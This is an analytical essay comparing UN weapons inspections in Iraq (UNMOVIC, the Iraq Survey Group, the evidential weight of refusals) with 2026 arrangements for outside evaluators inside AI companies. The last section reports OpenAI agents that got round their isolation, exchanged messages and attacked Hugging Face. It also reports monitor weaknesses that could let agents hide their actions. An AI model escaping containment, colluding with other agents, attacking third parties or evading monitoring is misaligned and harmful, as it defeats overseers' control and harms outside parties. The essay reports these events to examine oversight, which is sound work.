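Blix's organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) circulated in April, followed the panel closely on staffing. UNMOVIC would employ most of its staff directly and keep a roster of outside specialists, who would take its training courses first and receive UN contracts when it called them up. It could take experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. The rest could apply for jobs but had to compete with outsiders.

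Governments could give tips only to Blix or to the head of a small Office for Outside Information, who assessed them and passed them only to people Blix named. Blix explained the reasons in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today. UNMOVIC needed governments' information because defectors went to governments, but he thought there was almost as much disinformation as valid information and wanted one professional to judge it. The government that supplied a tip would decide whether inspectors could act on it. UNMOVIC would give nothing in return because, he said, "we are not in the intelligence-trading business."

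The rule's one exception allowed UNMOVIC to tell governments what it wanted to know, since otherwise it would have to wait for whatever they chose to send. But its questions also gave governments information. A government asked about a particular warehouse, for example, would learn that the inspectors had a reason to be interested in it.

A bigger gap was that UNMOVIC had no confidentiality agreement with Iraq. Blix noted that the IAEA's agreements with states require it to keep those states' information confidential, whereas UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council. The one-way rule kept inspectors from passing private findings to Washington, but the United States, as a Council member, received whatever UNMOVIC reported to the Council.

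Blix protected Iraq mainly by reading his mandate narrowly. He said his inspectors were to look for banned weapons, not for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns. This would have ruled out much of Ritter's study of the Special Republican Guard's routine, which he used to spot unusual movements. The rule would have been hard to apply if the president's guards were still hiding weapons, because UNMOVIC, like UNSCOM, would have had to choose between learning how the guards worked and giving up on what they hid.

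Blix had not investigated what went wrong at UNSCOM and told the magazine that he didn't think he needed to. He followed the practice he had set up at the IAEA. That was a reasonable way to start quickly, and the new staff probably had no way of questioning the American agencies involved. But it meant that nobody at the UN had fully established which methods his safeguards had to prevent.

### "We can never guarantee"

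In November 2002, as inspectors prepared to return, UNMOVIC told the Guardian that its team had 270 people from 44 countries, including 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 British (MacAskill, *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'*). Americans had been the majority of Kay's earlier parking-lot team. About a quarter of the new team had worked for UNSCOM. The UN paid everyone from Iraq's oil revenue, of which UNMOVIC received 0.8 per cent.

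Governments still provided about half the staff, and the rest had answered advertisements. The UN now paid the inspectors under contract and they had to follow its orders, but an expert from a government weapons laboratory would probably return there afterwards. According to Ritter, contracts had not stopped UNSCOM's inspectors from talking to their governments.

Earlier that year Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, had asked Blix to guarantee that there would be no more spies. According to Blix's spokesman, Blix replied that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated" and that the Iraqis would not have believed a guarantee anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Says It Welcomes Inspections* reported that, on his way to Baghdad, Blix repeated in public that he could not rule out spies on the team and said he would order any intelligence agents off it.

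The threat of dismissal could deter only people who expected to be caught. But Blix was sensible to be candid, because the first exposed agent would have discredited a guarantee, and UNSCOM's flat denials in January 1999 had looked bad within days.

Susan Wright, who had written about the takeover of UNSCOM by American intelligence, said that Iraq would expose its defences if it let in inspectors it believed were spying, but that the United States could use any resistance as a reason for war. Her comments appeared in a release by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American group that supplies commentators to the press.

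### Sixteen weeks of inspections

The Security Council had unanimously passed Resolution 1441 earlier that November. It gave inspectors the same immediate access to presidential sites as to anywhere else, which ended the special procedures Annan had negotiated in 1998. Inspectors could also interview Iraqis without officials present, inside or outside the country, and Iraq had to submit a complete new declaration of its weapons programmes.

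Inspections began on 27 November and continued until 17 March 2003. The UN withdrew its staff the next day, and the war began on 19 March, as Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, recorded. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives these totals:

| | Inspections | Sites | Sites not inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC | 731 | 411 | 88 |
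| IAEA | 237 | 148 | 27 |

Earlier inspectors had visited almost four fifths of the sites that UNMOVIC inspected. Much of the work was finding out what had changed since 1998, so inspectors identified the contents of each building, checked old tags on equipment and took samples.

In late February UNMOVIC told the Council, in the United Nations' *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), that it had made every inspection without notice, including those at presidential sites, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance. It also reported that Iraq let inspectors in promptly in virtually all cases. Blix later said that Iraq had never refused them entry.

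Some critics claimed that UNMOVIC routinely gave notice of its inspections. Blix and his spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, answered them in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* in June 2003. They said that the evening before an inspection, a team would tell its minder something like "the chemical team is leaving at eight", without naming a destination, and the Iraqi cars would follow. Blix accepted that Iraqis watched which way the convoy turned out of the Canal Hotel, the inspectors' base, and that minders could then warn sites along the road. Some teams drove around Baghdad first to confuse them. UNMOVIC named a site in advance only in a few cases where it needed special equipment there.

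Iraq often had some warning of UNMOVIC's inspections, as it had with Ritter's teams. Blix argued that a few hours' warning was too short to take apart a missile programme or remove a large stock of chemical weapons, but long enough to hide documents or vials. On that reasoning, UNMOVIC's inspections were good evidence about factories and large stockpiles, but much weaker about papers and small samples.

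### What the inspectors found

The most serious violation appeared in Iraq's own declaration, which described the Al Samoud 2, a missile that had exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres in tests. Blix took the data to a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States, who met in New York on 10 and 11 February and concluded that every version of the missile broke the limit. On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. It also ordered the destruction of rocket-motor casting chambers that UNSCOM had wrecked and Iraq had repaired.

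The other finds were small:

- Inspectors found a dozen empty 122-millimetre chemical warheads at an ammunition store, and Iraqis and inspectors found a few more at another.
- They found a stash of documents, some of them confidential, which a scientist may have taken home on his own initiative.
- Iraq dug up two whole R-400 aerial bombs, and the remains of what it said were 118 more, at the place where it claimed to have destroyed its biological bombs in 1991.

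Iraq also handed over the air force document that it had refused to give back to UNSCOM in 1998. The experts judged it authentic, but it raised new questions about how many chemical weapons Iraq had used.

Iraq cooperated least on interviews and on flights by the American U-2. UNMOVIC first asked to interview 28 people without Iraqi observers, and all refused. After Iraq promised in January to "encourage" them to accept, some did, and inspectors eventually held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested. Iraq accepted the U-2 flights on 10 February. The United States flew the U-2 and France flew a Mirage IV, and both planes could send digital pictures to New York within hours. Blix was also discussing Russian and German aircraft, which would have made UNMOVIC less dependent on any one government. His one-way rule covered what UNMOVIC handed over, but it could not stop a government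 from keeping pictures its own aircraft had taken.

Blix told the Council in June 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of continuing or revived programmes, or of significant quantities of banned items, apart from the Al Samoud 2 missile. He added that the long list of unaccounted-for items had not shrunk, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that the items existed, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). In 1997, UNSCOM had been less careful to distinguish between items that were unaccounted for and items that existed.

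Blix partly credited his inspectors' manners for the better access. He had promised not to humiliate, harass or provoke the Iraqis, and he thought pride was partly behind their quarrels with UNSCOM over whether five or ten inspectors could enter an empty house. His training courses covered national sensitivities and how to handle confrontations. This may have helped, but Iraq also faced a likely invasion. As in March 1998, the threat of force probably explains more of the improvement than politeness or UN contracts do.

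### What the tips were worth

Separating the inspectors from the intelligence services could have deprived UNMOVIC of expertise and leads. UNMOVIC did lose expertise, though most of UNSCOM's staff had left before Blix made his rules. By February 2003 UNMOVIC had trained 380 people of 55 nationalities, mostly specialists who had never searched for hidden weapons. Only 84 inspectors were in Iraq at the end of that month. The missile panel showed that UNMOVIC could borrow government experts for highly technical questions, for two days in New York, without sending them into Iraqi barracks.

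Leads were scarce at first. Blix had asked Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, and others for intelligence, and he received more after Resolution 1441 and a meeting with President George W. Bush. By the end of February, about a dozen countries had contributed and he had enough tips. Inspectors went to many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested but found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. One of these tips led to the stash of documents.

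Governments may have withheld their best information because they did not trust UNMOVIC with it. But Blix said in June 2003 that American search teams, which faced no such distrust from the intelligence agencies, had probably been to most of the remaining sites and not found the tips very helpful either. He was defending his own record, but the American searches over the following months found nothing to contradict him.

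UNSCOM's experience also suggests that the lost leads mattered less than one might expect. Blix's staff found in its records that UNSCOM had destroyed the vast majority of weapons before the end of 1994, and that Iraq had declared nearly all of them or their locations. Israel's help and the radio eavesdropping came almost entirely after that and did not lead UNSCOM to more weapons.

Blix did feel the lack of help with mobile and underground sites. In January 2003 he said in an interview, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that he could not guarantee finding them without "very good intelligence". His staff considered random road checks, with helicopters landing inspectors beside trucks to take samples. They asked several police forces how to run the checks, but none offered a good model. UNSCOM had been able to turn to Israel for help with the same problem, but had to show it the U-2 film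 in return.

### Whether the accusation returned

Blix said in 2003 that Iraqi officials occasionally accused UNMOVIC's inspectors of spying and called some of their questions illegitimate. The charge was much less of an obstacle than it had been in the 1990s, because Iraq kept letting inspectors into sites. *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004), Bonnie Azab Powell's account of a public interview at Berkeley, reports that Blix considered it a valid fear that inspectors would tell foreign intelligence agencies about Iraq's conventional weapons, making the weapons easy targets. He could promise that UNMOVIC would not pass on such information, but not that no individual inspector would.

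International staff and confidentiality agreements do not secure access either. The IAEA, whose practice Blix had copied, has both, and in June 2026 it was waiting to resume full monitoring in Iran after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 and February 2026. President Trump threatened to halt peace talks if Iran refused inspections, while Iran's foreign ministry said it planned no immediate visits. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, dismissed the exchange as "a war of words" and insisted that inspections would happen, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026). Iran also owed the agency a report on whether the strikes had destroyed or damaged any of its nuclear material. An honest report would let the IAEA account for uranium close to bomb grade, but if it leaked, anyone planning another attack could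 learn what the earlier strikes had missed.

Saudi Arabia negotiated its terms before any such crisis. The United States and Saudi Arabia drafted a safeguards text in 2026 for a planned nuclear cooperation deal, and the IAEA's board approved it, diplomats told Reuters in a report carried by The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Inspectors may go anywhere on a covered site with at least two hours' notice if they are already there, and at least 24 hours' notice otherwise. Any enrichment or reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material, must take place on a covered site. American lawmakers had not yet approved the wider deal, and Trump had made it conditional on Saudi Arabia normalizing relations with Israel.

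Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory". He was running for UN Secretary-General and needed the United States not to veto him, so his praise is weak evidence that the terms are good. By Blix's reasoning, two hours is too little time to remove an enrichment plant, and a host that knows the interval in advance can plan how to protect unrelated secrets in that time. But the text allows short-notice visits only at declared sites. Saudi Arabia has not signed the Additional Protocol, the agreement that lets the IAEA make snap inspections elsewhere, so the terms would not cover an undeclared camp like the one at Falluja.

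## 2003 onward: what Iraq had been hiding and what the searches had found

After the American-led invasion of March 2003, investigators could question Iraq's former rulers in custody, read captured files and enter almost any building. The American defence secretary and the director of central intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for banned weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth*, an article by Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman. Duelfer was the director's special adviser on these weapons, and the group's final report is usually called the Duelfer report.

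Duelfer was therefore judging an organisation he had helped to run. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) called him biased and said he must not hide the evidence behind secrecy. But he reported finding no weapons stocks, and this is hard to dismiss because finding some would have suited both UNSCOM, which had expected to find them, and the government that had just gone to war over them. His conclusion that Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild the weapons later is easier to doubt, because it made the old suspicions look reasonable.

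Much of the evidence on motives came from prisoners. According to the group's key findings, which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*, analysts gave senior detainees written "homework" and checked the answers against captured documents. The prisoners feared prosecution, and many blamed people who were dead or had fled. Hussein Kamel, whom Iraq had blamed for most of the deception, was a convenient choice because relatives had killed him soon after he returned from Jordan in February 1996.

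### What Iraq destroyed and what it kept

The Iraq Survey Group left open the possibility that a few weapons still existed in 2003, but not enough to matter militarily. It reached these conclusions about each type:

- **Chemical:** Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and did not resume production. The group found a small number of old, abandoned munitions. It could not check every depot, because Iraq had so much ordinary ammunition.
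- **Biological:** Iraq appears to have destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group judged that this covered all 25 missile warheads and at least 132 of the 157 bombs Iraq had declared, but it could not document the rest. One official kept some seed stocks, the cultures from which Iraq could grow more of an agent, until the group recovered them.
- **Missiles:** Iraq hid some long-range missiles until late 1991. The group found no evidence that it kept any after that.
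- **Nuclear:** The programme ended in 1991. In two cases, scientists who had worked on uranium enrichment kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative.

Saddam Hussein ordered the secret destruction in July 1991, after inspections had proved more thorough than he expected. Given the timing, the surprise search at Falluja days earlier may have helped push him into it. Amir al-Saadi, one of his advisers, later said the decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait, and the group thought it had prolonged the sanctions.

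Iraq kept its scientists. Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the president's secretary, wrote in custody that Saddam Hussein had told the scientists to "preserve plans in their minds", and Tariq Aziz said Saddam wanted knowledge kept in people's heads because inspectors might find papers. But the Iraq Survey Group found no written plan for rebuilding the weapons, and relied on what subordinates had heard Saddam say or had inferred. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, remembered him saying more than once that Iraq would not return to its old programmes if the Security Council kept its promises about weapons in the Middle East.

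Two other discoveries were less ambiguous. Iraq had designed missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres but built none. Its intelligence service also had laboratories that Iraq never declared to the UN, where it tested poisons, sometimes on people, mainly for use in the service's own operations.

### The archive's journey

The group also traced how the weapons documents had reached Kamel's chicken farm. In April 1991 Kamel ordered the weapons plants to hand over their technical papers, and trucks carried them to a meeting point in Baghdad, where the Special Security Organization (SSO) and the Special Republican Guard took charge of them. Some nuclear files were kept for a time in a railway wagon that shuttled between Baghdad and western Iraq. Other papers moved between safe houses, one of them near the Republican Palace.

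When Kamel fled in August 1995, a colonel in the Guard took the papers out of the city in seven to nine trucks, and his former commander told him to burn them. His men had burned about a quarter when new orders came to take the rest to Kamel's farm, reportedly because someone had thought of blaming Kamel. They unloaded the last boxes by seven in the morning. Inspectors later noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

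This confirmed much of what UNSCOM had said about the concealment mechanism, including the SSO's part in it, which Iraq had denied. Former officials also said that minders carried radio-interception equipment in their cars, and that an SSO officer travelling with a team would use a walkie-talkie code to warn the site it was heading for. In 1991, inspectors had often given notice, which let Iraqis take material away and bring it back once the team had left.

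### What the guards were protecting later

By the late 1990s the security services were using the same methods to hide different things. Before an inspection, the SSO's leaders told their staff to conceal anything about the president and his family, and papers on prisoners and human-rights abuses. Saddam Hussein's son Qusay ordered officers to hide his father's orders, war plans, staff lists and financial records, so they kept the papers at home until the inspectors had gone. Huwaysh's ministry hid evidence that it had illegally bought conventional arms from firms in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia.

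The group's evidence also bears on the obstructed search of a Baath Party headquarters that Butler reported to the Council just before the bombing of December 1998. A former senior official told the Iraq Survey Group that when inspectors visited a party headquarters in late 1998, Saddam Hussein himself ordered his staff not to let them in because he thought they could pinpoint his location for American bombers. The official said Saddam had nothing to hide there. The date and the building match Butler's report. The account comes from one unnamed official, but the fear was reasonable, since American forces bombed the barracks of the president's guards a few days later.

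In July 1998, by contrast, inspectors had found an air force document that Iraq did want to hide, which recorded its use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. Hussam Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, said the brigadier responsible had had more than an hour to hide it while the team waited at the entrance. A court sent the brigadier to prison. Amin said the leadership feared that Iran would use such records to sue Iraq for the deaths and suffering its chemical weapons had caused. Saddam Hussein then set up a committee to purge the arms industry of papers about the old programmes, so Iraq was still concealing evidence about banned weapons, though it no longer had the weapons themselves.

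### Why a disarmed country kept obstructing

Soon after the war, it became popular to explain Saddam Hussein's behavior as a bluff. PBS (2004) reported Duelfer's conclusion that he had wanted the world to think he had more weapons than he did. Iran was the obvious audience, because Iraq's leaders regarded it as their main enemy and believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved them in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. A ruler who wanted to keep Iran afraid would leave inspectors unsure and turn them away from suspicious buildings.

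A bluff works only if the enemy sees some sign of weapons, but Iraq spent years declaring that it had none and tried to destroy the records that would have kept the suspicion alive. Late in 2002 Saddam Hussein told his commanders to cooperate fully, hoping that inspectors would find nothing and the Council would lift sanctions. The best evidence of bluffing concerns his own army. Aziz said that the generals were surprised to learn in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and that their morale fell sharply. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that Saddam Hussein thought the United States must already know the truth, which would have made a bluff aimed at Washington pointless.

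Saddam Hussein's fear for his life fits the refusals better. A ruler who feared that inspectors would help someone kill or overthrow him would let them into pesticide plants but keep them away from his guards, his offices and anything that revealed his movements. Iraq did roughly that after 1995, cooperating with most routine monitoring, while the worst standoffs were over the Special Republican Guard, the SSO and the palaces. An officer cited in the Taipei Times article also claimed that Iraq blocked inspectors after 1995 only when it thought they directly threatened the president.

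Fear of assassination can't have been Iraq's only reason for concealment, because it doesn't explain why Iraq hid a 1980s record of chemical munitions or changed its story about missile launchers. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) offers an explanation. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much of their past cheating to reveal, but new admissions and continued denial both made the Council less likely to lift sanctions. When Iraq handed over the chicken farm archive as a sign of goodwill, for example, it got more aggressive inspections in return.

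Braut-Hegghammer adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its own officials. According to Mahmoud, Kamel had said in 1991 that he would order scientists to hide evidence of the biological programme in their homes. By 1996 the government was making weapons scientists sign promises to surrender any such papers, on pain of death. A scientist who had hidden papers on Kamel's orders now had reason to fear admitting it. In 1997 Huwaysh's employees handed over rooms full of documents, and he didn't know what became of them. In 2001 Saddam Hussein asked him whether there were any programmes "that I don't know about". Huwaysh assumed it was a test and said no.

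In a talk based on new primary sources, Braut-Hegghammer described Iraqi officials arguing among themselves over what to disclose and what to deny. Records from inside the government are one of the few ways to tell the three explanations apart, because all three would lead to much the same behaviour when inspectors arrived at a site. On the evidence so far, fear for Saddam Hussein's safety best explains the refusals at security sites after 1995, and past cheating best explains the missing papers and false stories. The wish to deter Iran may have made him less anxious to clear up the doubts, but there is little sign that it caused the obstruction.

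### What each method had found

UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) describes how inspectors pieced together Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX and its biological programme. It does not count discoveries by method, so the table below combines its examples with the main finds from earlier inspections.

| Method | What it helped to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No-notice searches | Uranium-enrichment magnets and bomb-design papers in 1991; the air force document in 1998 | Found no hidden weapons in 1996–98 |
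| Documents | Some records of the VX programme; the 1995 archive, which Iraq handed over | Iraq burned part of the archive and chose when to release the rest |
| Defectors | Information on VX in weapons; Kamel's flight also forced new admissions | Ritter thought Kamel's own technical information was limited |
| Supplier and import records | Large purchases of VX ingredients and of growth media, the nutrients for growing bacteria | Showed what Iraq had bought, but not what it still had |
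| Cameras and other routine monitoring | Little by way of hidden stocks, but they discouraged new production | Worked best at sites inspectors already understood |
| Sampling | Traces of VX breakdown products on factory equipment in 1997 | Missed biological work in 1991; laboratories disagreed about missile warheads |

The biological programme shows how little inspectors could learn from physical access alone. They visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ-weapons plant, every year from 1991 to 1994. They noticed its air defences, its bunker-like buildings and the weak commercial case for the animal feed it supposedly made. But samples from 1991 had tested negative, and the inspectors, judging by the standards of richer countries, thought the plant's safety precautions too poor for work with dangerous microbes. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq greatly expanded the plant between 1992 and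 1994. Inspectors then learned that Iraq had imported far more growth media than it could explain, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted having made biological agents at the plant.

A foot-and-mouth vaccine factory at Al Dawrah was even harder to detect, because a foreign company had built it for legitimate use and Iraq had converted it only briefly, with very few changes. Inspectors took no samples there before Iraq confessed in 1995.

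Monitoring is hard to evaluate because success means that nothing happens. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that Iraq secretly continued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 and halted them once the monitoring system was running. Iraq produced the Al Samoud 2 after the inspectors had left. UNMOVIC had an interest in defending inspections, and the embargo gave Iraq another strong reason to comply. But the Iraq Survey Group, which had no such interest, also thought that Iraq avoided making chemical weapons partly because it feared the consequences of discovery. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, concluded after nine months of post-war searching that inspections had worked much better than people had recognised before the war.

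The no-notice searches were most successful in 1991, when Iraq still had a great deal to hide and inspectors had intelligence on where to look. The concealment searches of 1996 to 1998 found no banned weapons or components and mainly produced evidence of concealment. The air force document was the most important find of those years.

Ritter had claimed that his teams would have found weapons if Iraq had given them proper access. The post-war evidence makes this very unlikely. Individuals had kept the items the group did recover, such as the seed stocks and the enrichment papers, so searching a security headquarters would probably not have uncovered them. Ritter was much more accurate about who was doing the hiding than about what they were hiding.

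### What a refusal proves

UNSCOM told the Security Council in 1997 that Iraq's obstruction tended to confirm that it had banned items. Refusing an inspection is evidence of banned items only if a country that has them is more likely to refuse than one that doesn't, and the larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. If the same guards protect the ruler and the suspected weapons, a country without banned items may refuse almost as often as one with them.

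Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let W mean that a site holds banned items and R that the host refuses entry. Then:

P(W given R) = P(R given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(R given W) × P(W) + P(R given not W) × P(not W)]

Suppose inspectors think there is an even chance that a site holds banned items, and that a guilty host would refuse entry 90 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates about Iraq.

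| Site | Chance that an innocent host refuses | Chance of banned items after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factory | 10% | 90% |
| Bodyguards' office, host has some fear of spying | 50% | 64% |
| Bodyguards' office, host is convinced that inspectors spy | 80% | 53% |

A refusal at the factory would be close to proof, but one at the bodyguards' office would barely change the inspectors' minds. The 53 per cent in the last row is 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) divided by 0.85 (0.45 + 0.8 × 0.5). Spying therefore hurts the inspectors too, because the more the host fears it, the less they can learn from being turned away.

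Repeated refusals don't add much evidence. Even if each were independent evidence, ten refusals at the bodyguards' office would raise the chance only from 50 to about 76 per cent. If all ten resulted from one standing order to protect the president, the later ones would add almost nothing to the first.

The inspectors would learn more from being let in. On the figures in the last row, a guilty host lets inspectors in 10 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent, so entry alone would lower the chance of banned items from 50 to 33 per cent. That assumes the host had no time to clear the building first, but in Iraq it usually did.

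Burned files, like refusals, are weak evidence of hidden weapons because fear of assassination could also explain them. Lies are somewhat better evidence, but Iraq kept lying until the war about how it had moved and destroyed its biological agents, and the people involved kept to the story for months afterwards. Traces of nerve agent and records of bulk purchases are stronger evidence because that fear can't explain them, but they showed only that Iraq had once made weapons, not whether it still had them.

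UNMOVIC concluded that trying to prove a negative leads to endless inspections. Iraq had to prove that it had no hidden weapons, and even some of its own ministers could not be sure of that. In autumn 2002 Saddam Hussein asked them, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" Huwaysh, one of the ministers, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why the United States would threaten Iraq so openly without irrefutable information.

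## September to December 2026: outside evaluators inside AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes for days. OpenAI meant to isolate these agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI let its researchers in to investigate what the agents had done. Their task was much like that of UNSCOM's inspectors, who also had to find evidence among someone else's secrets, but OpenAI had invited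 METR in.

### Two days that became six

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July, planning to stay for two days. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how the company had compiled the data it gave them, and it invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI hosted them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned.

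METR thanked OpenAI for this, and the sequence doesn't look like concealment, since the company was still investigating the attack and responded to complaints by handing over more. But the researchers got their best evidence last, and only because they had noticed that something was missing. A team that kept to the original two days would have had less evidence for its report.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. In return, the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

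Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each nonprofit also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes stricter terms than those of the Hugging Face inquiry. The two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could cut sensitive information. The researchers were not free to disclose the cuts.

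### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the industry to slow down. The first step in his plan was to put outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, said the same day that his company would do the same, and promised "employee-like access". Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported in an article carried by The Indian Express.

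On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. It did not specify how to carry out the evaluations. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Evaluators had already published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

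METR wanted investigators of incidents like the Hugging Face attack to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, asks for the same access as an employee, including any relevant data, logs and documents, even when the developer would like to hide something unflattering. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo also considers it essential to be able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

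In 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights and did almost nothing to protect Iraqi secrets unrelated to the inspections. The AI companies, by contrast, started with control over their secrets, and the evaluators had to bargain for access.

### What the companies feared

In mid-October, Reuters reported on the negotiations, citing anonymous sources. Two of them said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, because they feared evaluators' staff could take trade secrets to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

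Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, which left open the possibility that the report accurately described some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied wanting approval over full reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions, though evaluators in that summer's monitoring test could not disclose them.

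The companies had some reason to worry. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and an evaluator who has seen two companies' training methods can't forget one while advising the other. But a strict ban on serving two companies would have excluded the evaluators with the most experience. Observers can also hinder evaluations, as Iraq's minders showed, because employees may say less about their employer's mistakes when a colleague is listening.

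### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, in the middle of these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes this account and notes that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

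Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

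Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. The three wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang didn't give this reason for her own dismissal, but warned colleagues that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

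On 9 October OpenAI said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. The company offered no evidence, saying that it generally kept employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because someone whose job is to explain an incident to investigators has to decide every day how much to tell them, and may disclose something that the employer only later decides was off limits. Whatever the reason for the firings, other OpenAI employees now had reason to be careful about what they told evaluators.

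### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its arrangements on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

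Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a cut was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes these terms in Spanish from Anthropic's own post.

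Two of the rules are meant to keep information from reaching rivals. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will try to share the details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. METR must keep the embedded team's work from its other staff, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects. These rules let METR keep working for several companies, which a strict ban would have prevented.

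METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has this lowest level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

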